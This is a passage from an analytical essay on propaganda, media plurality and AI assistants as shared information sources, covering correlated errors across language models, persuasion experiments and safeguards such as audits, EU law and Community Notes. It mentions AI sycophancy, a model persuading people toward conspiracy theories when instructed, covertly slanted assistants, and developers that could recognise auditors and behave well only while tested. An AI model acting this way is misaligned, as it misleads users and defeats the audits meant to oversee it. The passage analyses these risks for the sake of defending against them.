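The policymakers in this model don't suspect that anyone has selected the evidence. Real policymakers might, just as Argentines learned to correct for their government's bias, but they would find it hard to know how much to correct because every study they saw would be genuine. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that outright fraud is riskier than selective sharing and often less effective. They also found that journalists who try to be fair by giving both sides equal coverage can unintentionally mislead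 the public in the same way.

Propaganda can reverse Zollman's advice about communication. Weatherall and colleagues cite research by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which the propagandist sends biased data to the scientists themselves. Scientists then do best when they are highly connected, because they have more honest data to weigh against the biased data. A community therefore can't choose the safest amount of communication without knowing whether bad luck or deception is the greater threat.

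### Outlets that tell audiences what they want to hear

News companies compete for customers, who may want something other than accuracy. In "The Market for News" (2005), the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer modelled readers who enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. If all readers share a belief, competing newspapers slant their reports towards it, and competition lowers the price without making the news more accurate. If readers are divided, two rival newspapers each serve one side and may slant their reports further than their readers' views. Someone who reads both can still work out roughly what happened, but few people have a reason to buy the newspaper they dislike.

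Even readers who want only the truth can give newspapers a reason to slant their reporting, as Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in "Media Bias and Reputation" (2006). Suppose a reader is 80 percent sure that inflation is low and thinks a newspaper is equally likely to be always right or right only half the time. If the newspaper reports low inflation, the reader's confidence that it is always right rises from 50 to 62 percent. If it reports high inflation, that confidence falls to 29 percent. A newspaper with solid evidence of high inflation therefore loses credibility by publishing it.

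The incentive changes if readers later learn the truth. Once they know that inflation was high, their confidence in a newspaper that reported high inflation rises to 67 percent, and they know that one that reported low inflation is bad. Competition helps in this model because a rival's report makes it more likely that readers will learn the truth. It helps least on subjects where the truth never becomes clear, such as a secret intelligence operation.

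"What Drives Media Slant?" (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) compared the language of more than 400 American newspapers with phrases that Republican and Democratic members of Congress favoured, such as "death tax" and "estate tax" for the same tax. Readers' politics explained about a fifth of the variation in the newspapers' language, and owners' identities explained far less. This is reassuring about the risk of owners imposing their views, at least in a competitive market, but it also means that adding more owners may do little to correct an audience's mistakes.

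### How to measure plurality

Regulators often measure media plurality by counting owners or adding up market shares within one medium, such as television. In "Media Power" (2018), the economist Andrea Prat proposed an index based on people's attention. If someone follows four news sources, each counts as having a quarter of that person's attention. A source's *attention share*, a, is the average of these fractions across the population. An owner's attention share is the sum of the shares of its sources.

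In Prat's worst case, voters believe everything they hear, and the largest lead that an owner could overturn by slanting all its coverage is

a/(1 − a)

Suppose honest coverage would give one candidate 62.5 percent of the vote, a lead of 25 percentage points over her only opponent. If an owner with 20 percent of all attention praises only the opponent, the leading candidate keeps 80 percent of her favourable coverage. Her vote falls to 80 percent of 62.5, which is 50 percent, and the election is tied. An owner with half of all attention could overturn any lead.

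Two sources with equally large audiences can differ greatly in power. A television channel and a newspaper might each reach 60 percent of the population. If a third of the channel's viewers follow nothing else and the rest each follow three other sources, the channel has an attention share of 30 percent, enough to overturn a lead of 43 points. If the newspaper's readers all follow three other sources each, its attention share is 15 percent, enough to overturn a lead of only 18 points.

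These figures are upper limits. Real voters grow suspicious and already have opinions, and experiments on persuasion have found much smaller effects than the index allows. The index is more useful for comparing owners than for predicting elections.

It can also understate the danger if sources with different owners share an origin. Suppose four AI assistants from four companies each have 5 percent of the public's attention. Each could overturn a lead of about 5 points on its own. If somebody slanted all four at once, for instance through text they all learned from, together they could overturn a lead of 25 points.

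### Different AI models make the same mistakes

A person who checks one AI assistant's answer with another may not get an independent second opinion. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining mistakes may therefore be the same.

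Models sold under different brand names may share an origin. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. The match doesn't prove that one came from the other, but a customer who used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied Kish's formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. The figure for human judges was 5.8. The models' majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, about the same as the best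 single model. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

Agreement between models is still some evidence that an answer is right. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, far more often than any single model. But people who assumed the models were independent would have expected unanimous answers to be almost certainly right.

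Tests on quite different subjects have found the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but that answer often lost the vote.

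Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent. Chen would have expected about 2.3 percent, based on how often pairs of models failed together. The 5.2 percent figure is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that comparing models two at a time understates the risk that they will all be wrong.

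Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims, both would accept 4 percent of them if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.36, which was the average within a model family by one of the researchers' measures, both would accept 9.8 percent. With the 0.26 they found between families, both would accept 8.2 percent. In their data the improvement was smaller still, and by another measure there was none. Making either model more accurate would usually help more.

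It is less clear how similar the models are on questions that have no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different companies' models often gave very similar responses to open-ended requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 models and found a river in 80.5 percent of the responses, but also many less common images. Of the 12 topics they tried, time was one of those with the least varied responses.

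Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that answers to the same request always resemble each other somewhat, and that the original study had no human answers to compare with. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish that models are too alike, though they don't deny the claim.

Assistants that search the web draw on more varied material. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that OpenAI's models cited Reuters most often, Google's cited the Times of India's website group, and Perplexity's cited the BBC. However, *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that Baidu's and Google's summaries could be similar in meaning even though they cited largely different websites. Citing different pages doesn't guarantee a different answer, although similar answers aren't a concern if they are correct.

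These shared errors make rival assistants a poor defence against mistakes in the material they all learned from, including planted propaganda. Shared errors matter much less if one company secretly alters its own assistant, because its rivals would not have the alteration and users who compared answers could notice it, as they could have when Grok began to talk about South Africa.

### The case for a common source

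In the 1960s, about 90 percent of Americans who watched the evening news watched one of three networks, according to Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026). The networks relied heavily on official sources and sought the widest possible audience. This gave the public shared facts and high trust in institutions, but it also helped the government wage a war based on lies. Cable television and the internet then gave more people a voice and left the public with fewer facts in common.

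Several writers argued in 2026 that AI assistants could restore some of that common ground. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, the journalist Dylan Matthews called AI an "epistemically converging" technology, one that brings people's ideas of reality closer together. The philosopher Dan Williams argued that social media had shifted power from experts to the public and that language models shift it back. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes him calling language models a "technocratising force".

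The argument has a good economic basis. Social media companies earn money by holding people's attention, and outrage holds attention well. In *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, Kotran (2026) argues that AI companies build their models mainly for businesses, whose lawyers and bankers need accurate answers. People who ask the same models about politics then benefit from that accuracy.

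An honest assistant could also give people the benefits of pluralism without making them read fifty newspapers. In the example of the ten scientists, the propagandist could mislead a policymaker who relied on one of them. An assistant that had read all ten studies would report that the treatment worked for 60 of 100 patients, and the propagandist's one unfavourable study would make little difference.

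Some evidence suggests that assistants bring people closer to expert opinion. Many users of X ask Grok to check other people's posts. In a study of 188 posts summarised in *Fact-check?* (2026), Grok's verdicts matched a professional fact-checker's about as often as the fact-checkers' verdicts matched each other (57.9 percent versus 59.3 percent), even though Grok's owner is a prominent critic of the established press. But the fact-checkers disagreed so often that their verdicts are a weak standard of truth.

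The strongest evidence comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In "Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI" (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then answered their reasons with evidence in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later, which is impressive because conspiracy believers have a reputation for ignoring evidence. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of a sample of the AI's claims as true and none as false. However, the participants had agreed to the conversation, and committed believers may never ask an assistant to challenge them.

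John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tried to estimate the effect on public opinion as a whole. He ran political discussions between simulated users and several assistants, and concluded that the assistants would "nudge people away from the most extreme positions" (quoted in UnHerd, 2026). He calculated each user's new opinion by giving 80 percent of the weight to the old opinion and 20 percent to the assistant's answer.

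James Rosen-Birch objects in UnHerd that no experiment supports this 20 percent figure. The study Burn-Murdoch cited had tested AI systems instructed to persuade, and ordinary assistants don't have such instructions. The averaging also guarantees that users move towards the assistant. If two users start at 10 and 90 on a 100-point scale and the assistant answers 50 to both, a 20 percent shift puts them at 18 and 82. The simulation can therefore show the assistants' positions, but not how far real people would move towards them.

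Rosen-Birch also points out that assistants tend to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call *sycophancy*. If the assistant answered 20 to one of those users and 80 to the other, they would end up at 12 and 88, barely closer than before. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which sycophantic chatbots endorsed users' views almost 50 percent more often than other people did, and users preferred such chatbots. This is Mullainathan and Shleifer's problem again, except that one product can now slant its answers for each customer. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, the polarisation researchers Brady and Finkel also reject the view that AI will moderate opinion.

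### What if the common source stops being accurate?

The same conversations can also spread conspiracy theories. In "Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies" (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. A version without safeguards raised belief when told to argue for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. The ordinary version had similar effects. Participants rated the AI more highly when it argued for the conspiracy. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead, and a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief.

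This result seriously weakens the case for a common source. An assistant has some advantage when it tells the truth, but the person who writes its instructions can choose to give that advantage up. The correction also required a second, honest conversation, which people would not get if their only source was the assistant that had misled them.

Suppose people are right about disputed facts 85 percent of the time when they rely on a mixture of sources, and would be right 98 percent of the time if they all relied on one honest assistant. Suppose also that a captured assistant would always mislead them on the subjects its controller cares about. On those subjects, people would still be right more often on average with the single assistant, as long as the chance of capture is below 13 percent.

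That is too favourable to the assistant, because it treats every mistake as equally harmful. When people rely on a mixture of sources, somebody usually has the right answer and can point out the others' mistakes, but if everyone relies on one assistant, they all share its mistakes. The American networks of the 1960s were accurate about most things, but they shared the government's errors about the war.

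Williams compares AI assistants to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to gather facts for citizens and officials. But according to Hvylya, Williams accepts that experts can be wrong and that relying on AI could reduce the variety of ideas. He calls his thesis highly speculative.

### Competing developers and plural AI systems

If several developers offered accurate AI assistants and users could switch easily, people could have much of the benefit of a common source without depending on one company. Each developer would know that a rival might expose its slant. Such competition would limit deliberate control better than it would limit mistakes that the assistants share. It would work only while the companies remained independent and people were willing to switch, and ChatGPT already dominates in the United States. Competition could even make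 assistants more sycophantic if users move to whichever one agrees with them most.

Other proposals would build variety into a single product. Ghosh and colleagues suggest showing several AI personas side by side, each with a different perspective or field of expertise, so that users have to compare answers instead of accepting a single one. This might reduce sycophancy and make people think harder. But the personas would usually run on the same underlying model, so they could share its errors, and the company behind it could choose which disagreements to show. Researchers have mostly evaluated plural AI systems with automated scores or experts, not with ordinary users.

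Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the instructions in prompts reliably made models' responses more diverse, without any retraining. Hallgren and colleagues argue that an AI system that helps with science should be able to hold several theories at once and report how strongly it supports each. A user could then see that an answer was disputed, which a single confident reply would hide. Neither method would give a model new evidence.

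Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to catch some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answer. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, both must be wrong about one of them. The test misses models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, so it would catch careless mistakes more easily than a well-planned lie.

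Independent evidence is harder to supply than a variety of answers. Specialised systems that learn from different groups of experts would help, as a model by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues found. Marchal and colleagues recommend keeping records of where information came from, which would also help because they could show a reader that ten apparently separate reports all go back to one. But somebody still has to collect prices, interview witnesses and repeat experiments, and an AI system that only reads other people's work can't do that work.

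## Which institutional safeguards work, and who guards them?

Somebody has to pay the people who collect prices and interview witnesses, and whoever pays them can pressure them. Laws, regulators, auditors and crowds of volunteers can limit that pressure, but a controller can try to capture these safeguards too.

### Public broadcasters and statistics offices

A government can influence a broadcaster's coverage without bribing anyone if it can dismiss the director at will or cut the broadcaster's budget after an unwelcome report. The usual protections are long fixed terms for directors, dismissal only for misconduct, appointment by more than one body, and funding that parliament sets years in advance.

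There is some evidence that public broadcasting helps. A comparison of 20 Western democracies scored each country's vulnerability by how much people distrusted the news media, how often they thought they came across false news, and how hard they found it to tell fact from falsehood. Countries where more people watched public television every day tended to be less vulnerable. The statistical model predicts that if daily viewing in Britain fell from 46 percent of the population to the American level of about 10 percent, Britain would move from twelfth most vulnerable country to sixth.

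With only 20 countries, the link falls just short of statistical significance, and people may watch public television because they already trust the news. The scores also measure confidence, not accuracy, so a country that believed everything a captured broadcaster said would look resilient. Hungary came out as the most vulnerable country, but Hungarians had good reason to distrust much of their media.

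Outside review can help protect official statistics. Andreas Georgiou took over Greece's newly independent statistics office in 2010 and revised the 2009 budget deficit upward to 15.4 percent of national income. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, accepted his figures after years of doubting Greek data. But Greek prosecutors pursued him for years over claims that he had inflated the deficit, and in 2017 a court convicted him of publishing the figures without his board's approval. The figures stood, but other statisticians could see that publishing them had led to his prosecution.

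Long terms help protect independent regulators from the government of the day, but they can also keep that government's loyalists in office after it loses power. Members of Hungary's Media Council, which regulates broadcasters, serve for nine years, and from 2010 Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to fill every seat.

A new government then has to choose between leaving loyalists in place and overriding the rules protecting their posts. In December 2023, Poland's new government dismissed the heads of public television and radio by bypassing the media council its predecessor had set up. Euractiv's *Ungarns Medien* reports that, more than a hundred days after taking office in Hungary, Péter Magyar's government had begun to dismantle the old propaganda system but was itself accused of political pressure.

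### Ownership limits and the European Media Freedom Act

Buying the media's silence costs more when outlets have separate owners, so many democracies limit how much of the media one owner may hold. These limits work only if someone enforces them. In 2018, owners close to Hungary's government gave more than 400 outlets to a single foundation. The government declared the merger of national strategic importance, which exempted it from review by the competition authority.

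The European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) moves some of this supervision out of national control. According to EUbusiness, it requires governments to respect editorial freedom, give public media adequate and predictable funding, and appoint their managers transparently. Outlets must also disclose who owns them. Other rules cover media mergers and state advertising, which Fidesz had used to reward friendly outlets. Mérték, a Hungarian media-monitoring group, reports in *Monitoring the implementation of the European Media Freedom Act* (2026) that the Act has been in full force since 8 August 2025.

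The EU has been slow to enforce its media rules in Hungary. The European Commission, the EU's executive, began a case against the country on 11 December 2025 (Shelton, 2025, *EU slams Hungary over media infringement, threatens ECJ suit*). It alleged failures concerning public media, ownership transparency, mergers and state advertising, and gave Hungary two months to reply (Telex, 2025, *European Commission launches infringement procedure over conditions in Hungarian media*). The Commission's reports had criticised the Media Council's lack of independence every year without leading to legal action (Barki, 2026, *Infringement procedure against Hungary for failing to comply with EMFA and AVMSD*).

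Hungary had meanwhile asked the EU's highest court to annul the whole Act, and Liberties (2026), a civil liberties group, reported that the case was still pending in January. Voters removed the government in April, so little of the credit for ending Hungary's media capture belongs to the Act.

The Act also leaves governments considerable discretion over how public media are run and funded. Members of the European Parliament feared that a reorganisation would weaken RAI, Italy's public broadcaster. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen replied that the Commission could still take Italy to court and that people could already rely on the Act before national judges, but that it "does not prescribe specific governance and funding models" (Bonini, 2026, *EU warns Italy over RAI*). Politicians can put pressure on public media by underfunding them, according to *The EMFA and safeguards to media pluralism*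 (Albanesi, Bailly and colleagues, 2026). In October the Czech government rushed through an overnight vote in a dispute over public media funding, according to the European Federation of Journalists' *Czechia* (2026).

Another part of the Act tries to stop social media platforms from simply deleting journalists' work. The platforms have published their first reports on how often they still intervene, but Pitz (2026), in *Ein Privileg, das kaum ankommt*, finds that the numbers give an incomplete picture. Van Drunen (2026), in *Institutionalising platform dependence*, makes the more basic objection that the Act may strengthen the platforms' power over journalism, because it lets them run the procedures that protect journalists. On this view, only structural measures would reduce that power.

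### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans certain kinds of manipulation, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. But a case has to meet all of these conditions:

1. The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
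3. Somebody therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The eight-week experiment on basic income shows how narrow this is. A hidden instruction to argue against users' views might well count as deceptive. But it moved opinion too little for anyone to identify a particular user who had decided differently, and a changed opinion about a welfare payment would be hard to call significant harm. An assistant that selected only true facts favouring one side might not even meet the first condition. The Act does count harm to groups, so steering that led thousands of people to miss a vote would be more likely to qualify.

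The Act doesn't cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. National authorities do much of the enforcement, so a government that liked what an assistant was telling people could choose not to enforce the Act against it.

If a broader ban let officials punish any answer they considered manipulative, they could use it against accurate answers they disliked. The narrow conditions let a lot of steering through, but they also make the law hard to use for censorship.

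### Outside audits and published instructions

Velez and colleagues conclude from their experiment that a company would have to argue openly to change opinions much, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate. Open persuasion is also easier to audit. *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from the research organisation Forethought, describes "flip tests" for such audits. An auditor asks an assistant to judge two cases that are identical except for the company, party or client involved. If the assistant excuses its own developer for something it condemns in a rival, the auditor has found a bias without having to decide which answer was right.

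Audits are much less likely to detect steering when it is rare. If a company slants one answer in a thousand, an auditor who asks 500 random questions has a 39 percent chance of receiving at least one slanted answer, and might not recognise it. The auditor would have to ask about 3,000 questions to raise that chance to 95 percent.

Publishing a model's instructions makes the source of a slant easier to find, as when outsiders traced a slant in Grok's explanations to a single line. With a dated public log of changes, an auditor could also compare answers from before and after each change. Neither measure would reveal a slant trained into the model. A developer might also recognise the auditor and behave well only during the test, much as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while one was running. Auditors therefore need ordinary accounts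 that the developer can't trace to them.

Auditors also need independence from the companies they check. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India ("Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms", 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others re-check some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI companies may be harder to audit than factory emissions, but the same arrangement would remove an auditor's main reason to please them. Whoever ran the central fund would then need oversight.

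### Community Notes

X's fact-checking system, Community Notes, lets volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, without any official deciding what is true. Other volunteers rate the notes, and a note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes this requirement as the central principle meant to prevent capture by one ideological group.

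A rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The software predicts the rating that person u will give note n as

r(u,n) = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the overall mean. The rater's intercept, iᵤ, measures how lenient the rater is, and the note's intercept, iₙ, measures how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which the software estimates from past ratings. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that in practice the scale closely matches left and right. If the rater and the note are on the same side, fᵤfₙ is positive, and the model attributes some of the rater's approval to politics.

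The software chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. A note counts as helpful if iₙ is at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it is −0.08 or lower, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Notes in between need more ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, adds that fₙ must lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and that a note must pass several smaller checks.

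Suppose μ is 0.3 and all raters are equally lenient, so iᵤ is 0. Ninety raters are on one side (fᵤ = 1) and ten are on the other (fᵤ = −1).

| | Average rating from the 90 | Average rating from the 10 | Overall average | iₙ | fₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Note B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.5 | No |

For note B, the larger side's ratings require 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 1, and the smaller side's require 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0, so iₙ = 0.2 and fₙ = 0.5. Note B would win a simple vote, but X would show note A, because a camp's size doesn't matter once the model's viewpoint term accounts for the camp's approval.

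The table ignores the penalty, which holds back notes that have few ratings. In Laprevotte's analysis, a note with k ratings gets roughly

iₙ = r × k/(k + 9)

where r is the score it would approach if many more ratings of the same kind came in. Note A, with r = 0.5, would score only 0.26 after 10 ratings and would reach 0.40 after 36. This makes it harder for a few friends to push a note through, but it also delays good notes. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had passed every other check in the main scoring system, and found that a third of them would reach the threshold if they received enough further ratings like the ones they had. Among the older notes in that third, 44 percent received no more ratings from eligible raters after their first day.

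### Speed, coverage and AI-written notes

Community Notes seem to work when they appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite studies in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 46 and 62 percent, and another in which 97 percent of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate.

Most notes never appear, however. Laprevotte reports that X publishes 9 percent of them, on average 26 hours after the post, and that Meta, which uses a similar system, publishes 6 percent. Earlier research found that roughly 80 percent of a post's engagement was over by the time its note became visible. Some extremely late notes raise the 26-hour average, and *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) gives a median of 15.3 hours from a post to its first helpful note. Health notes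 do particularly badly. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9 percent of them never collected enough ratings for a verdict. Notes don't seem to reform the people they correct either, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026).

A Grok-based program wrote 41 percent of all Community Notes proposed in June 2026 and 52 percent of those that X showed, according to Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok. The daily number of helpful notes has risen by 86 percent since the first AI writers joined in September 2025. Human raters still decide which notes appear.

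Li and Bakker tested their own AI writer, which produced 1,614 notes over three months. Raters of all political leanings liked its notes better than human ones, although the advantage was smaller among raters on the right. But 13 percent of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18 percent of the human notes. Timing probably explains much of this gap. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings.

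Community Notes resists capture better than a panel of fact-checkers would, because X publishes its code and data and anyone can recompute the scores. Laprevotte did so, and was able to show that an extra favourable rating can sometimes lower a note's score. But the system has several weak points:

- **Raters.** Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5 to 20 percent of raters could suppress helpful notes they had targeted, and research showing that accounts can game the system by pretending to agree across party lines.
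- **The owner.** X sets the threshold, decides who may rate, and could change either or close the system. Its own AI program now also writes most of the notes that people see, so a slant in Grok could affect which errors get a correction, even if raters rejected every slanted note.
- **Shared errors.** If both camps believe the same captured source, as they might under centralised control, a false note can pass and a true one can fail. The software also uses only one scale of viewpoints, so it can't tell whether a note has support across some other divide, such as religion or region.

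Forethought proposes extending such notes to the whole internet. It estimates that an AI-written note would cost 1 to 10 cents per post, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. It also proposes software that highlights misleading rhetoric, ratings of the reliability of public figures' past statements, and tools that trace a claim back to its original evidence. Forethought expects the main obstacles to be social: people may not use the tools, unreliable sources would attack them or set up rival ones, and people with poor ratings might sue.

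Its version of Community Notes would also use AI to predict which notes readers would find helpful, so that notes could appear before anyone had rated them. That would remove the delay, but whoever controlled the model could decide what people saw during the hours that matter most. Tracing a claim to its evidence carries less risk, because readers can check each step themselves.

### Bodies that judge what AI says

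In "Truthful AI" (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed that AI systems should be required to avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. Unlike a ban on lying, this standard doesn't require anyone to prove what a machine intended. One kind of institution would test AI systems before release, and another would judge complaints about particular statements afterwards.

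They also warned that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda. The danger is greater than with an ordinary regulator, because a ruling could change what every approved assistant tells its users. If a captured body ruled that a true report of corruption was negligent, the law would require developers to train their models to stop repeating it, and rival assistants would all make the same error.

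The risk would be smaller if the body ruled only on claims that outsiders could check, published its evidence, and could attach corrections to statements but not remove them. It would be slower to stop falsehoods, and some harmful ones would stay up.

### Government leverage over developers

A government can influence AI answers without a truth commission if developers depend on it for contracts or permission to operate. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that developers should not build into models. A company that broke the terms could lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

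Parts of the order would serve as a safeguard under any government. It allows companies to comply by disclosing their instructions and evaluations, and it covers only what federal agencies buy. But the government that pays for the models also judges whether they are neutral, and a developer may adjust one model for everybody rather than maintain a separate version for officials. A later government could also reverse the order's meaning without changing its wording.

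In its dispute with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, the Pentagon applied a harsher kind of pressure. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, recounts the court rulings. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

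The appeals court accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, though nobody in this case tried to change what Claude told the public. Every developer has that ability, and the changes to Grok's instructions showed that it is a real danger. But if it is enough to justify a designation, a government could threaten any developer with one when it disliked the answers the developer's assistant gave.

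### Four answers to the problem of the guardian

*Separation of powers* means that nobody appoints or pays their own judge. It partly worked for Anthropic, which won in one court and lost in another. It fails when one party can fill every post, as Fidesz could in Hungary. It works better when at least one judge is outside the government's control, as Eurostat was for Greece. But outside judges have their own politics, and the European Commission took years to act against Hungary.

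A *sunset clause* makes a power expire unless lawmakers renew it. This would suit emergency controls on information, since officials would have to defend the controls again in public. But renewal can become routine. Section 702, the American law that allows surveillance of foreigners' communications without individual warrants, has an expiry date, and Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Sunset clauses are particularly weak against control of belief, because a controller who has used the power successfully will also control the debate about renewing it.

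*Rival auditors* offer better protection, as long as none of them can silence the others. Suppose a controller has an independent 20 percent chance of influencing each of three auditors. If any one auditor can publish a warning, the controller must influence all three to suppress it, and the chance of that is 0.8 percent. If all three must approve the warning, the controller needs to influence only one, and the chance of suppression rises to 49 percent. If the same minister appoints all three, the chances are no longer independent, and having three auditors may be little better than having one.

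A *right of exit* lets people leave a source they no longer trust. For AI assistants, this would mean that users could take their saved conversations and preferences to a competitor, so that switching was easy. No official has to decide who is right, and companies feel pressure even if only some users leave. But exit doesn't correct errors that all the competitors share, and people use it only if they find out that something is wrong.

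Employees are often the first to find out about manipulation, so their ability to leave and speak matters as much as users' ability to do so. In August 2026, a 482-page dossier came out in which anonymous staff at Hungary's national news agency had documented political manipulation. Euractiv reports that they compiled it over ten years, but the public saw it only after the government had lost power.
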